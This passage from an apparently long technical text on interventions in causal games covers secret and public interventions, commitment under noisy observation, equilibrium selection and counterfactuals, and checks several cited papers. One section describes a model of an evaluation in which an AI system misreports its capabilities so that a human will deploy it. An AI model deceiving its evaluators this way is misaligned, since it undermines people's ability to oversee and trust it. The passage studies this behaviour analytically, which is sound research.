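As before, the price is 120 minus total output, and each firm produces 30, which earns it 900. Now someone orders firm 1 to produce 60. Firm 2 hears of the order and firm 3 doesn't, so firm 3 still produces 30. Firm 2's best response is then

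60 − (60 + 30)/2 = 15

This assumes firm 2 knows firm 3 is unaware. If firm 2 thinks firm 3 has also heard of the intervention, it expects firm 3 to cut its output to 20, so it produces 20 itself.

| Who knows of the order | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rival | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm 2, which knows that firm 3 doesn't | 60 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 900 | 225 |
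| Firm 2, which thinks that firm 3 does | 60 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 600 | 200 |
| Both rivals | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1200 | 400 |

In both middle rows only firm 2 has seen the order. The results differ because firm 2 has different beliefs about firm 3.

### Building interventions from simple parts

Mishra and colleagues first break interventions down into primitive ones. An intervention can act on a variable of the game or on a mechanism variable, and it can be hard or soft. In the job-market game, the four combinations look like this:

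- **Hard, on a game variable:** secretly send a worker to university.
- **Soft, on a game variable:** secretly let a lottery decide whether the worker goes.
- **Hard, on a mechanism variable:** publicly fix the worker's decision rule, or the share of hard workers.
- **Soft, on a mechanism variable:** publicly change how a mechanism is determined, for example by making the cost of university depend on the firm's hiring rule.

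Their first theorem concerns the soundness and completeness of the primitives. Soundness means that any combination of primitives is a valid intervention on a causal game. Completeness means that the primitives can reproduce any intervention.

Completeness is a weaker claim than it sounds, because the decomposition can be trivial. Any intervention that doesn't change the set of variables leaves each one with some table or relation, and one can install these one at a time. Hard interventions aren't needed, since fixing a variable at x is the same as giving it a table that puts all the probability on x. The theorem doesn't help find a short decomposition or an intervention that achieves a particular aim. It also doesn't cover edits that add or remove players, which Dadgostari and Nazemi allow.

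### Putting the parts in order

A list of primitives doesn't settle who knows about them. The second theorem of Mishra and colleagues therefore divides the intervention into batches P₁, P₂, … and the agents into groups A₁, A₂, …, so that each group responds to the batches up to its own and to none of the later ones. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Apply P₁ and find the rational outcomes of the resulting game.
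2. Choose one of them and fix the decision rules of group A₁ as they are in that outcome. Leave the other agents free.
3. Apply P₂, solve the game again with A₁'s rules held fixed, and fix the rules of A₂.
4. Continue until every agent has a policy, then make any changes that nobody sees.
5. Compute the probability or payoff in question. Repeat for every choice of rational outcome along the way.

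In the market, firm 3 forms the first group. Its batch is empty, and the firm settles on 30. Firm 2 forms the second group. Its batch contains the order to firm 1, and the firm settles on 15. Ordinary public and secret interventions are special cases in which a single group contains all the agents. In the public case the group sees everything, while in the secret case it sees nothing and the change comes at the end.

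Algorithm 1 in the paper is meant to carry out this calculation, but two of its steps are reversed. Lines 6–8 fix the rules of group Aⱼ before lines 9–10 apply batch Pⱼ, so each group would choose before the batch it is supposed to see. Firm 2 would stay at 30 despite having heard of the order, and the price would fall to 0, as if neither rival knew. Even a fully public order would be treated as secret. The theorem and the paper's examples both require the batch to be applied first, so this is probably a slip in writing out the algorithm. Swapping the two blocks of lines corrects it.

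The corrected procedure suits cases where the groups form a chain, each seeing everything the previous group saw and perhaps more. There is no such chain if firm 2 has heard only of an order to firm 1, and firm 3 only of a tax on firm 2. One cannot get around this by applying a change, fixing the rules of those who see it, and undoing the change before the next group chooses, because later groups respond to the fixed rules as if they knew them. For example, if one fixes firm 2's output at 20, withdraws the order, and lets firm 3 choose, firm 3 produces 33⅓ because it takes firm 2's cut into account. In reality, firm 3 has no reason to suspect the cut and produces 30.

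### A secret commitment

Mishra and colleagues apply their method to the commitment game from the previous section. If the follower plays L, the leader gets 2 from T and 1 from B. If the follower plays R, the leader gets 4 from T and 3 from B. The follower prefers L against T and R against B, so a public commitment to B gives the leader 3. If the leader keeps the commitment secret, the follower expects T and plays L. The outcome is then (B, L), which gives the leader 1 according to the paper's payoff table, although Mishra and colleagues write that the leader gets 2. The leader would get 2 by not committing.

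The correction matters because a payoff of 2 would make a secret commitment merely useless, when in fact it costs the leader 1. Suppose the leader commits to B and the follower finds out with probability q. A follower who doesn't find out suspects nothing and plays L. The leader expects

3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

which is more than 2 only if the follower is more likely than not to find out.

### A reward that only Alice sees

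Another of their examples adds a reward to the Prisoner's Dilemma that Alice sees and Bob doesn't. Mishra and colleagues report that the prisoners' total payoff falls from −4 to −4.5. Before any reward, the total is −5 if Alice alone cooperates, so the figure fits a reward that is worth 1/2 to her in that case. To trace the calculation, suppose that a prisoner who cooperates receives 1/2 if the other defects and 3/2 if both cooperate. The payoffs become

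| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | (1/2, 1/2) | (−9/2, 0) |
| Alice defects | (0, −9/2) | (−2, −2) |

If both prisoners know of the reward, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and in a third, each prisoner cooperates with probability 5/6. Neither prisoner wants to cooperate unless the other is at least that likely to do so.

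Suppose first that Bob's rule is fixed before Alice chooses. He has not seen the reward, so he defects. Alice would then get −9/2 from cooperating and −2 from defecting, so she defects too. The reward has no effect, and the total stays at −4.

Now suppose Alice's rule is fixed first. We apply the reward, pick the equilibrium in which both cooperate, and fix Alice's rule at cooperation. Bob then chooses without the reward and defects. Alice gets −4.5 and Bob gets 0, for a total of −4.5.

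Only the second order produces the reported fall, and it relies on Alice expecting Bob to respond to a reward he has never heard of. If she knew he did not know about the reward, she would defect.

This doesn't depend on the reward chosen here. To make Alice cooperate with someone she knows will defect, a reward would have to be worth at least 3 to her, the difference between −5 and −2. The total would then be at least −2, which is better than −4. So the total can fall only if Alice is mistaken or uncertain about what Bob will do.

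### Beliefs about other agents' beliefs

Suppose Alice isn't sure whether Bob has seen the reward, but thinks he would cooperate if he had. She should cooperate if she thinks the probability that he has seen it is at least 5/6.

Even if Alice and Bob have both seen the reward, they both defect if each thinks the other hasn't, because each then expects the other to defect. Cooperation may also fail if Alice knows that Bob has seen the reward but thinks that he thinks she hasn't. A list of which agents saw which changes can't distinguish these cases.

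In *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) extend multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) to represent such beliefs. Their model contains a set of possible views of the situation, one of which is correct. Each view consists of a diagram of the game and, for every agent, a probability distribution over the views. Because the views refer to one another, a few of them can describe beliefs about beliefs to any depth. A coherence condition ensures that agents know their own beliefs.

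The case of the partly visible reward needs three views:

- In the correct view, the reward exists, Alice is certain of the second view and Bob is certain of the third.
- In the second view, the reward exists and both prisoners are certain of this view.
- In the third view, there is no reward and both prisoners are certain of this view.

Under these beliefs, Alice may cooperate while Bob defects. If Alice knows that Bob has seen nothing, she is certain of the correct view and defects.

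Their main example is an evaluation in which a human decides whether to deploy an AI system. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low ones otherwise. It observes its capability level, then reports "high" or "low". The human sees both the true level and the report. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying. The system gets 1 if deployed and −1 if not.

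The system has misunderstood the test. The system is certain that the human can see only the report and gets a payoff of 1 for deploying a system with low capabilities and −5 for deploying one with high capabilities. It also thinks that the human shares this view. In the game it imagines, there is an equilibrium in which it always reports "low" and the human deploys it whenever it reports "low". The human's expected payoff would be 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, which is better than never deploying.

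In the actual game, the human deploys only honest systems. The system expects a payoff of 1 but gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, because the human detects its deception whenever its capabilities are high. If it had understood the test, it would have reported truthfully and received 1.

Since the 1960s, game theorists have usually handled differing beliefs with a method due to John Harsanyi. It adds a chance variable that determines what each agent knows, and assumes that all agents start with the same probabilities for it, called a common prior. This works for a firm that thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of a secret lottery, but it fails in the evaluation game because the system gives the correct view zero probability in every view. Any common prior that fitted the system's beliefs would also give the correct view zero probability, so the true situation could never arise.

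Nash equilibrium also fits these models badly. It requires each agent's policy to be a best response given that agent's own beliefs. The human is certain which game is actually being played, so any plan for the imagined game is a best response for the human, even deploying at random. An equilibrium can therefore have the system expecting random behaviour from a human it considers perfectly rational.

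Foxabbott and colleagues propose a recursive best response instead. They cut the chain of beliefs off at a finite depth, assume a policy at the bottom and work upwards. In the example, they suppose that the system thinks the human expects truthful reports:

1. A human who expects truthful reports, and sees nothing else, deploys when the report is "low".
2. The system expects this and always reports "low".
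3. The actual human predicts this, sees the true level and deploys only when the report is true.

Every step after the starting assumption is a best response to the beliefs at that level, but the starting assumption can change the answer. If the system thought the human expected it to misreport every time, it would expect the human to deploy when the report was "high", and would always report "high". The actual human would then deploy it only in the one case in ten when its capabilities were high. Using the method therefore requires evidence about where an agent's reasoning stops, as well as what it has seen.

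### Commitments seen through noise

A follower may know that the leader has moved but receive an unreliable report of the move. In the graph, the leader's decision has an arrow to a chance variable, the report, which has an arrow to the follower's decision. Unlike in the hard intervention on Π₁ that defined commitment, the follower is not told the leader's rule, so it has to combine the report with its expectations about the leader's move.

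Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise eliminates the leader's advantage. In the game with T and B, suppose the report is wrong with probability ε, whichever action the leader takes. Can the leader always play B in equilibrium?

A follower who expects B with certainty treats any report of T as an error and plays R whatever the report. The leader can then switch to T without affecting the follower's reply and get 4 instead of 3, so this isn't an equilibrium. If the leader always plays T, the follower treats any report of B as an error and plays L, and the leader has no reason to change. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies. Even if only one report in a million is wrong, the leader gets 2, as if the follower had seen nothing.

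The argument needs both reports to be possible after either action. If the follower instead sees the true action with probability q and otherwise sees nothing, there is a pure equilibrium with B when q is at least 1/2. In this equilibrium, the follower plays R unless it sees T. If the leader switched to T, it would get 2 if seen and 4 if not, an average of 4 − 2q, which is no more than 3. So a report that sometimes fails to arrive is less damaging than one that is sometimes false.

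van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. They show that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation when the noise is small.

In the game with T and B, the follower prefers R whenever the probability of B is at least 1/3. Let the leader play B with probability μ, and let the follower always play R after a report of B. After a report of T, the follower is indifferent if

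με / [με + (1 − μ)(1 − ε)] = 1/3

which gives μ = (1 − ε)/(1 + ε). The follower can then mix after a report of T in just the proportions that leave the leader indifferent between its own actions. It must play R there with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε), and the leader's expected payoff is

3 − ε/(1 − 2ε)

With one report in ten wrong, the game has three equilibria:

| Leader plays B | Follower plays R after a report of T | Follower plays R after a report of B | Leader's payoff |
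|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | Never | 2 |
| With probability 1/19 | Never | With probability 5/8 | 17/8 |
| With probability 9/11 | With probability 3/8 | Always | 23/8 |

If one report in a hundred is wrong, the leader in the last equilibrium plays B about 98% of the time and gets 2.99, still less than the 11/3 from the best public mixture. It has to play T occasionally, because otherwise the follower would ignore reports of T, but the risk of triggering L stops it from playing T more often.

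In *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, Turocy (2016) mentions that Bagwell himself had noticed the mixed equilibrium. The disagreement is therefore about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens combine elements of two earlier theories of equilibrium selection, and their combined theory selects the equilibrium that preserves the leader's advantage.

An advantage of the pure equilibrium is that each player would strictly lose by departing from it. In the mixed one, the leader is indifferent between T and B, so its own payoffs give it no reason to keep to the probability of 9/11. But the pure equilibrium requires the follower to be almost certain beforehand that the leader will play T. If one report in a hundred is wrong, a follower who receives a report of B should play R if it gave B even a 0.5% chance before the report. As reports become more accurate, an even smaller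 prior chance of B is enough to undo Bagwell's result.

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with a different signal quality. The behavior of experienced players didn't support his result, which is evidence against the pure equilibrium as a prediction. But it doesn't by itself show that people mix as van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium requires.

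### How far the mixed equilibrium helps

Noise is generally less of a threat to commitment than Bagwell's example suggests. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) allow any number of leaders and followers. They find that, for almost all payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with a little noise. Accidental ties in the payoffs can break this result.

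Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, gives a case in which mixed strategies don't help. The leader must buy an essential input before it can act, and the supplier sets the price. No mixed equilibrium under imperfect observation is then close to the outcomes under perfect observation. An analyst can't treat the leader's costs as fixed in such a market, because another agent sets them.

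Observation can also be accurate but costly. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, a small cost of looking at the leader's action reduces equilibrium payoffs to what they would be if nobody could look. In the market with two firms, firm 2 wouldn't pay to look if it knew which output to expect from firm 1, so firm 1 would have to vary its output at random to keep firm 2 looking. But however often firm 2 looks, firm 1's expected profit has a single peak as its output increases, so firm 1 has no reason to randomise. Firm 2 therefore never looks, however small the cost, and each firm produces 40 and earns 1600, instead of the leader earning its usual 1800.

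In the game with T and B, the leader can be indifferent between two separate actions, so it can randomise. If looking reduces the follower's payoff by 0.01, then in one equilibrium the leader plays B with probability 0.99, and the follower looks half the time and otherwise plays R. The leader expects 3 from either action, and the follower's expected gain from catching an occasional T exactly offsets the 0.01 lost by looking. As with noisy reports, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader always plays T and gets 2.

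*Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) studies a contest in which the follower can buy a more or less precise signal of the leader's action. The contest has a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment, and the leader's profit is higher than in the standard contest with perfect observation.

*The Fragility of Commitment* also finds that commitment regains its value if players are not perfectly rational. In a quantal-response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often than worse ones but sometimes make mistakes. The follower therefore cannot be certain what the leader has done, so it has a reason to pay to find out.

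## Measuring an effect when there are several equilibria

If a game has one equilibrium before a change and one after it, the effect of the change is the difference between the two. For example, when demand rose in the market with two firms, each firm's output went from 40 to 50. With several equilibria, each pairing of an old equilibrium with a new one can give a different effect.

A claim such as "the worker expects at least 4" is therefore incomplete until one says which equilibria it covers. Hammond and colleagues list several ways to complete it. One can say whether the claim holds in every equilibrium or only in some, report the lowest and highest values, or assume a probability for each equilibrium and take the average.

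### When everyone becomes hard-working

Mishra and colleagues want to raise the probability that a worker in the job-market game gets a job. They require the worst equilibrium after the intervention to do at least as well as the best one before it:

min P(job) over equilibria after ≥ max P(job) over equilibria before

The intervention makes every worker hard-working, and the firm and the workers both know this. The firm then gains 3 from hiring and loses 1 from rejecting, so it hires every kind of applicant it expects to meet. If some workers studied and others did not, the firm would hire them all, so nobody would have a reason to study. This leaves two kinds of equilibrium: either nobody studies and the firm always hires applicants without a degree, or everybody studies and the firm would hire an applicant without a degree with probability at most 4/5. Every worker is hired in both.

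Before the intervention, every worker also gets a job in the equilibria where nobody studies or everybody does. In the remaining equilibrium, the probability of getting a job is 17/20, the average of 9/10 for hard workers and 4/5 for lazy ones. The highest probability before the intervention is therefore 1, and the intervention meets the requirement.

Leaving the game alone fails the requirement not to make things worse, because the requirement compares every new equilibrium with every old one, and 17/20 is less than 1. This comparison guards against a move from a good equilibrium to a bad one, which could happen even in an unchanged game. If the agents never randomise, doing nothing passes, because every worker gets a job in all the remaining equilibria.

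The same intervention looks different for other quantities:

| | Before | After | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a job | 17/20 or 1 | 1 | 0 to 3/20 |
| Worker's expected payoff | 7/2, 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | −1 to 3/2 |
| Firm's expected payoff | 1/2 | 3 | 5/2 |

The firm gains 5/2 whichever equilibria occur. The worker may gain or lose, and loses 1 if nobody studied before the intervention and everybody does afterwards. The worker's worst case rises from 7/2 to 4 and the best case stays at 5, but comparing these cases supports only a weaker claim, since it doesn't rule out the loss. The worst case rises only because the intervention replaces lazy workers with hard workers, for whom a degree costs less. A hard worker's expected payoff is either 4 or 5 both before and after the intervention.

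### Averaging over equilibria

An average turns the set into one number, but the number depends on the weights. Giving each equilibrium the same weight sounds neutral until one has to decide what counts as one equilibrium. For the worker's expected payoff, three reasonable ways of counting give three effects:

- **Each family counts once.** The average rises from 25/6 to 9/2, an effect of 1/3.
- **Each equilibrium without randomisation counts once.** Two of them have nobody studying, because the firm may plan either to hire or to reject an unexpected graduate, and one has everybody studying. The average rises from 9/2 to 14/3, an effect of 1/6.
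- **Equal weight for equal ranges of the firm's hiring probabilities.** The family where nobody studies has a range of length 1. The family where everybody studies has one of length 3/5 before and 4/5 after, and the middle family is a single point with no weight. The average rises from 4.44 to 4.56, an effect of 0.12.

Hammond and colleagues use equal weights in their insurance example, where they report that the ban on different prices reduces switching by 14.4 percentage points. The savvy customers of each firm are indifferent between staying and switching. Depending on which of them switch, the share is 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72% before the ban, and 0% or 43.2% after it. If indifferent customers always stay, however, the effect is zero, and if they always switch, it is −28.8 points. Without any assumption about ties, it can be anywhere from −72 to +43.2. (The reported prices are not an equilibrium,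 as an earlier section showed, but the weights would matter in the same way if they were.)

Even if everyone agrees on the weights, an average effect doesn't show how many people gain. Suppose that, both before and after the change, nobody studies with probability 1/2 and everybody studies with probability 1/2. A hard worker gets 5 when nobody studies and 4 when everybody does, so the average effect is zero. No hard worker's payoff changes if the same kind of equilibrium always continues, but every hard worker's payoff changes by 1 if it always switches. Telling these two possibilities apart requires a probability for each pair of old and new equilibria.

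### Selecting an equilibrium by fixing a rule

An intervention can also be a way to choose between equilibria. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games*, describe a household where a robot can cook or help to take out the rubbish. The human can take out the rubbish, which works only if the robot helps, or call for outside help. The payoffs are, with the robot's first:

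| | Human takes out the rubbish | Human calls for outside help |
|---|---|---|
| Robot helps | (2, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Robot cooks | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

Liu and colleagues list two equilibria. In one, the human and the robot take out the rubbish together and each gets a payoff of 2. In the other, the robot cooks, the human calls for outside help, and each gets 1. There is also a third, in which each chooses the joint task with probability 1/2, so they work together a quarter of the time and each has an expected payoff of 1.

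If the robot's rule is publicly fixed at helping, the human's best response is to take out the rubbish, and both get a payoff of 2. This passes the strict test that Mishra and colleagues use, since 2 was also the best payoff before. The human has to know about the rule for this to work. If the human has already planned to call for outside help, a secret change to the rule leaves the human's payoff at 1 and gives the robot 0.

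Liu and colleagues define the causal effect of such an intervention, which they call a pre-policy, on a desired outcome y as

effect = Σ P(y | π) P_after(π) − Σ P(y | π) P_before(π)

The first sum runs over the rational outcomes π after the intervention, and the second over those before it. With infinitely many outcomes, the sums become integrals. P_after and P_before are the probabilities of each rational outcome, and the definition includes no method for obtaining them.

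In the household example, y is the pair working together, which is certain after the intervention. If the cooperative equilibrium had probability w before the intervention and the mixed one had probability v, the effect is 1 − w − v/4. The effect is 1/2 with equal weights on the two equilibria without randomisation, and 7/12 with equal weights on all three. If the pair were already cooperating, the effect is 0.

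The uncertainty about w and v doesn't affect which rule is best to fix. Liu and colleagues point out that the second sum is the same for every intervention, so the best rule is the one that maximises the first. Here the human has only one best response to a robot that always helps, so we can compute the first sum for that rule without assuming any probabilities.

### A guarantee that fails with an indifferent follower

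In Proposition 4.1, Liu and colleagues claim that one agent's rule can be fixed in a way that does not lower the probability of the desired outcome, and that some choice of rule achieves the largest possible effect. They assume that this probability is an upper semicontinuous function of the rule, which means that it may jump, but its value at a jump must be at least as high as the values it approaches nearby.

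The second claim follows from the standard theorem that an upper semicontinuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its maximum. The commitment game with actions T and B shows why the assumption is needed. Suppose the desired outcome is that the leader plays T and the follower plays R. The probability of this outcome rises with the leader's probability of T up to the tie at 2/3 and is 0 beyond it, so there is a maximum only if the follower plays R at the tie.

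The first claim is false as stated. In one counterexample, the follower always gets 0, and the leader gets 1 if both choose the same side and 0 otherwise. The desired outcome is that they choose the same side. Without randomisation, there are two equilibria, both left and both right, and the desired outcome is certain in each.

Now fix the leader's rule at left with probability p. The follower is indifferent, so left and right are both best replies. If they are equally likely, the probability of a match is

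p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2

Every rule, including the ones the leader uses in equilibrium, lowers the probability from 1 to 1/2. The assumption holds because a constant function is continuous. The claim would be true if we also assumed that, when an agent's rule is fixed at the one it used in the equilibrium most favourable to y, the other agents keep the rules they used there.

Liu and colleagues explain their choice of assumption with rock-paper-scissors, where a small change in one player's rule can cause a jump in the other's. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the first player publicly plays rock with probability 1/3 − ε and each of the others with probability 1/3 + ε/2. The second player's expected payoffs are

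- rock: 0
- paper: (1/3 − ε) − (1/3 + ε/2) = −3ε/2
- scissors: (1/3 + ε/2) − (1/3 − ε) = 3ε/2

The second player therefore always plays scissors, however small ε is, and their probability of playing paper drops from 1/3 in the usual equilibrium to 0. The first player's expected loss is only 3ε/2, so a tiny intervention can change behaviour a lot while barely affecting payoffs.

The example doesn't satisfy their assumption. If the first player plays rock slightly more than a third of the time, the second always plays paper. Upper semicontinuity would require the second player to always play paper against an even mixture too, but in the example the second player does so only a third of the time. A best rule for inducing paper still exists, because any small excess of rock is enough. The assumption is sufficient for a maximum to exist, but not necessary.

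### Games without an equilibrium

All these measures require at least one equilibrium. Nash's theorem guarantees one in any finite game if each agent can randomise over whole policies, which lets it coordinate its choices at different decisions. In a causal game, however, an agent randomises separately at each decision, so an equilibrium may not exist.

For example, a company sends a van and an armed escort by the north or the south road, and a robber waits on one of them. One dispatcher chooses the van's road and another the escort's, without seeing each other's choice. They are one agent, because both work only for the company. The delivery succeeds if the van and the escort take the same road and the robber is on the other. The company gets 1 for a success and the robber gets 1 for a failure. If a, b and d are the probabilities that the van, the escort and the robber choose north, the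 chance of success is

ab(1 − d) + (1 − a)(1 − b)d

Whatever d is, the company does best to send both vehicles down the same road with certainty, since separate coin tosses would split them half the time. The robber's best response is to wait on that road, but the company would then switch to the other, so no policy profile is an equilibrium. If a single coin toss chose the road for both vehicles, there would be an equilibrium, with a success rate of 1/2.

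The problem is that the company's two decision rules depend on each other. The best road for the van depends on the escort's rule, and vice versa. Hammond and colleagues describe a condition, sufficient recall, that rules this out. It requires that the arrows of strategic relevance between each agent's own decision rules form no loop, and it guarantees that an equilibrium exists. Loops between different agents' rules, such as the one in the job-market game, don't affect this guarantee.

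An agent with perfect recall, which remembers everything it observed and did, also has sufficient recall. An agent with sufficient recall can still forget what doesn't matter. For example, a shopkeeper who sets prices in two unconnected towns doesn't need to remember the first price when choosing the second.

The game with the van still has a rational outcome, because the best-response relation tests each decision rule separately. If the van, the escort and the robber each toss a coin, deliveries succeed with probability 1/4, and changing any single rule gains nothing. The company could raise this probability to 1/2 by changing the van's and the escort's rules together. An analyst who computes effects from rational outcomes would therefore be describing a policy that the company has good reason to abandon.

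Liu and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.2 that fixing some decision rules in advance can restore sufficient recall and so guarantee an equilibrium. If the van's rule is publicly fixed, the company has only one decision left and the loop disappears. They illustrate the result by fixing both rules of an agent that makes two decisions, although fixing one would be enough. In their proof, they also remove every loop in the relevance graph, but sufficient recall doesn't require removing all of them.

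They recommend this because stable outcomes make human-AI interaction predictable, but a stable outcome can still be bad. If the van always goes north, the robber waits there and no delivery succeeds. If it goes north with probability a, the success rate in equilibrium is a(1 − a), which is at most 1/4. Letting the escort's dispatcher see the van's road also removes the loop, and it gives a success rate of 1/2. The van takes each road with probability 1/2, the escort follows, and the robber picks the van's road half the time.

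Fixing a rule can also eliminate every equilibrium in pure strategies, as Liu and colleagues note. Suppose a host decides whether two guests play matching pennies, and prefers to cancel. If the host cancels, the guests' choices don't matter, so any choices they make form an equilibrium. If someone forces the host to hold the game, the only equilibrium has both guests randomising.

### What carries over to a counterfactual world

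To answer a counterfactual question, one first keeps only the equilibria that fit the observation and updates the probabilities of the random variables. Then one applies the intervention and computes the result.

For a secret change, every decision rule carries over. Suppose we want the expected payoff that a worker who did not go to university would have had if someone had secretly sent them. The equilibria where everybody studies don't fit the observation. If nobody studies, we learn nothing about the worker's temperament from the observation, and the payoff can be anywhere from −3/2 to 7/2, as it was for the secret order. If half of the hard workers study, someone without a degree is hard-working with probability 1/3, so the average cost of university is 5/3 and the payoff is 10/3. Hammond and colleagues give 7/2 as the only answer, which is correct only if nobody studies and the firm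 would have hired every graduate.

For a public change, one has to decide which rules carry over. Hammond and colleagues discuss two principles for deciding this. Under the simplicity principle, no rules carry over, so one solves the changed game afresh. Under the closest possible world principle, one keeps as many of the actual rules as possible.

In the household example, suppose a neighbour decides whether to bet that the robot and the human will take out the rubbish together. The neighbour's bet gains 1 if they do and loses 1 if they don't. Nobody in the household cares about the bet. We observe that the pair work together and the neighbour wins the bet. How much would the neighbour have won if the prize had been 2 and everyone had known this?

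The natural answer is 2, because the prize doesn't affect the household. The closest-world principle gives this answer because it keeps the household's rules. Under the simplicity principle, the household might have been in any of its three equilibria. In the equilibrium without cooperation, the neighbour doesn't bet and gets 0. In the mixed equilibrium, a bet would yield 2/4 − 3/4 = −1/4 on average, so the neighbour doesn't bet there either. The answer is then 0 or 2, even though we know the pair work together.

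Hammond and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but mostly use the simplicity principle, because it is easier to apply and closer to earlier work on causal models with loops. The choice of principle makes no difference in their example. Suppose the worker's rule is never to study. If it had publicly been to always study instead, the firm would have hired every graduate and the worker's expected payoff would have been 7/2 under either principle.

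Keeping the agents' old decision rules is harder to justify when the change affects agents who respond to each other. If nobody studies and everyone then becomes hard-working, the old rules still form an equilibrium. One could keep them and conclude that the workers' expected payoff would have been 5, or solve the game again and get 4 or 5, depending on the equilibrium. The choice depends on whether one thinks people tend to stay with an equilibrium that still holds.

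### Changes that move the lowest and highest equilibria

Sometimes one can predict the direction of an effect without choosing an equilibrium. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied supermodular games in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (1990). In these games, each player's actions run from low to high, and a player gains more from moving up if the others move up too. Under mild technical conditions, such a game has a lowest and a highest equilibrium, and all the others lie between them. If a change makes moving up more attractive to every player, neither the lowest nor the highest equilibrium can fall.

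For example, four shops each decide whether to open on Sundays. An open shop pays a cost and gets 1 for every other open shop, because open shops attract customers to the street. The cost is 0.5 each for two of the shops, 2.2 for the third and 3.2 for the fourth. A closed shop gets 0.

To find the lowest equilibrium, start with every shop closed and let them respond. No shop wants to open alone, so they all stay closed. To find the highest, start with every shop open. The fourth closes because 3 is less than 3.2, then the third closes because 2 is less than 2.2, and the other two stay open. Now the town announces a subsidy of 0.4 for each shop that opens:

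| | Lowest equilibrium | Highest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | No shops open | Two shops open |
| Subsidy of 0.4 | No shops open | Four shops open |

Comparing every old equilibrium with every new one would allow anything from a loss of two open shops to a gain of four. But if the shops adjust from where they were, the number open cannot fall, because no open shop wanted to close in the old equilibrium and the subsidy makes closing even less attractive. If two were open, the third now opens, and then the fourth does.

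The theorem doesn't cover equilibria between the lowest and the highest. The household game is also supermodular, with working together as the high action. If the payoff from working together rises from 2 to 3, the lowest and highest equilibria don't change. In the mixed equilibrium, each player must now choose the joint task with probability 1/3 instead of 1/2 to keep the other indifferent, so they work together one time in nine instead of one in four. If the three equilibria were weighted equally, average cooperation would fall from 42% to 37% because the reward for it rose.

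Many games are not supermodular. In the market with three firms, for instance, each firm produces less when the others produce more.

### Improvements that don't depend on the equilibrium

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2021) consider people who delegate a game to representatives and can change the representatives' instructions. They look for changes that are certain to be Pareto improvements even if nobody knows how the representatives will play. Their method relies on the assumption that representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in their action labels.

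Imagine two owners who send programs to bargain over a site. Each program can press its claim or yield. If both press, there is a lawsuit:

| | Program 2 presses | Program 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 presses | (−5, −5) | (2, 0) |
| Program 1 yields | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |

In two equilibria, one program presses and the other yields. In a third, each program presses with probability 1/6, and each owner's expected payoff is 5/6.

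Suppose the owners can agree to settle any clash by arbitration, which reduces each owner's loss from a clash from 5 to 2. If the programs take this into account, each presses with probability 1/3 in the new mixed equilibrium, and each owner's expected payoff falls to 2/3. Both owners are worse off because clashes, though less harmful, are more common.

The owners can avoid this by instructing their programs to keep treating a clash as a loss of 5. The programs then face the same game as before and have no reason to play it differently. Whether or not the programs play one of the three equilibria, each owner gets the same as before if there is no clash and loses 3 less if there is one. In the mixed equilibrium, a clash happens with probability 1/36, so each owner's expected payoff rises from 5/6 to 11/12.

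In a causal game, this intervention changes the owners' payoffs but not the programs'. No arrow leads from the owners' payoffs to the programs' decision rules, so the programs have no reason to change those rules.

However, each owner has an incentive to cheat. If one program presses with probability 1/6, the other owner could secretly instruct its own program to always press, and would expect 2(5/6) − 2(1/6) = 4/3 instead of 11/12. The agreement is therefore safe only if each owner can check the other's instructions to its program.

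## Cooperation in social dilemmas

In the household game, publicly fixing the robot's rule so that it helps produced cooperation because the human then preferred to do their part. The same intervention fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If an order binds Alice to cooperate and Bob knows it, he still defects, because defection is his dominant action. Alice gets −5, and the two spend a combined five years in jail, compared with four without the order.

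In a social dilemma, each player gains by not cooperating, although everyone would be better off if all cooperated. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the simplest example. When Alice and Bob play it, an intervention to make Bob cooperate has to change his payoffs or make Alice's behaviour depend on his.

### Fines and rewards

Suppose that anyone who defects pays a fine f, measured in the same units as the years in jail:

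| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | (−1, −1) | (−5, −f) |
| Alice defects | (−f, −5) | (−2 − f, −2 − f) |

If Bob cooperates, Alice prefers to cooperate when f is greater than 1. If he defects, she prefers to cooperate only when f is greater than 3. An announced fine therefore has three possible results:

- **Below 1:** mutual defection is the only equilibrium.
- **Between 1 and 3:** mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. In a third, each prisoner cooperates with probability (3 − f)/2.
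- **Above 3:** mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

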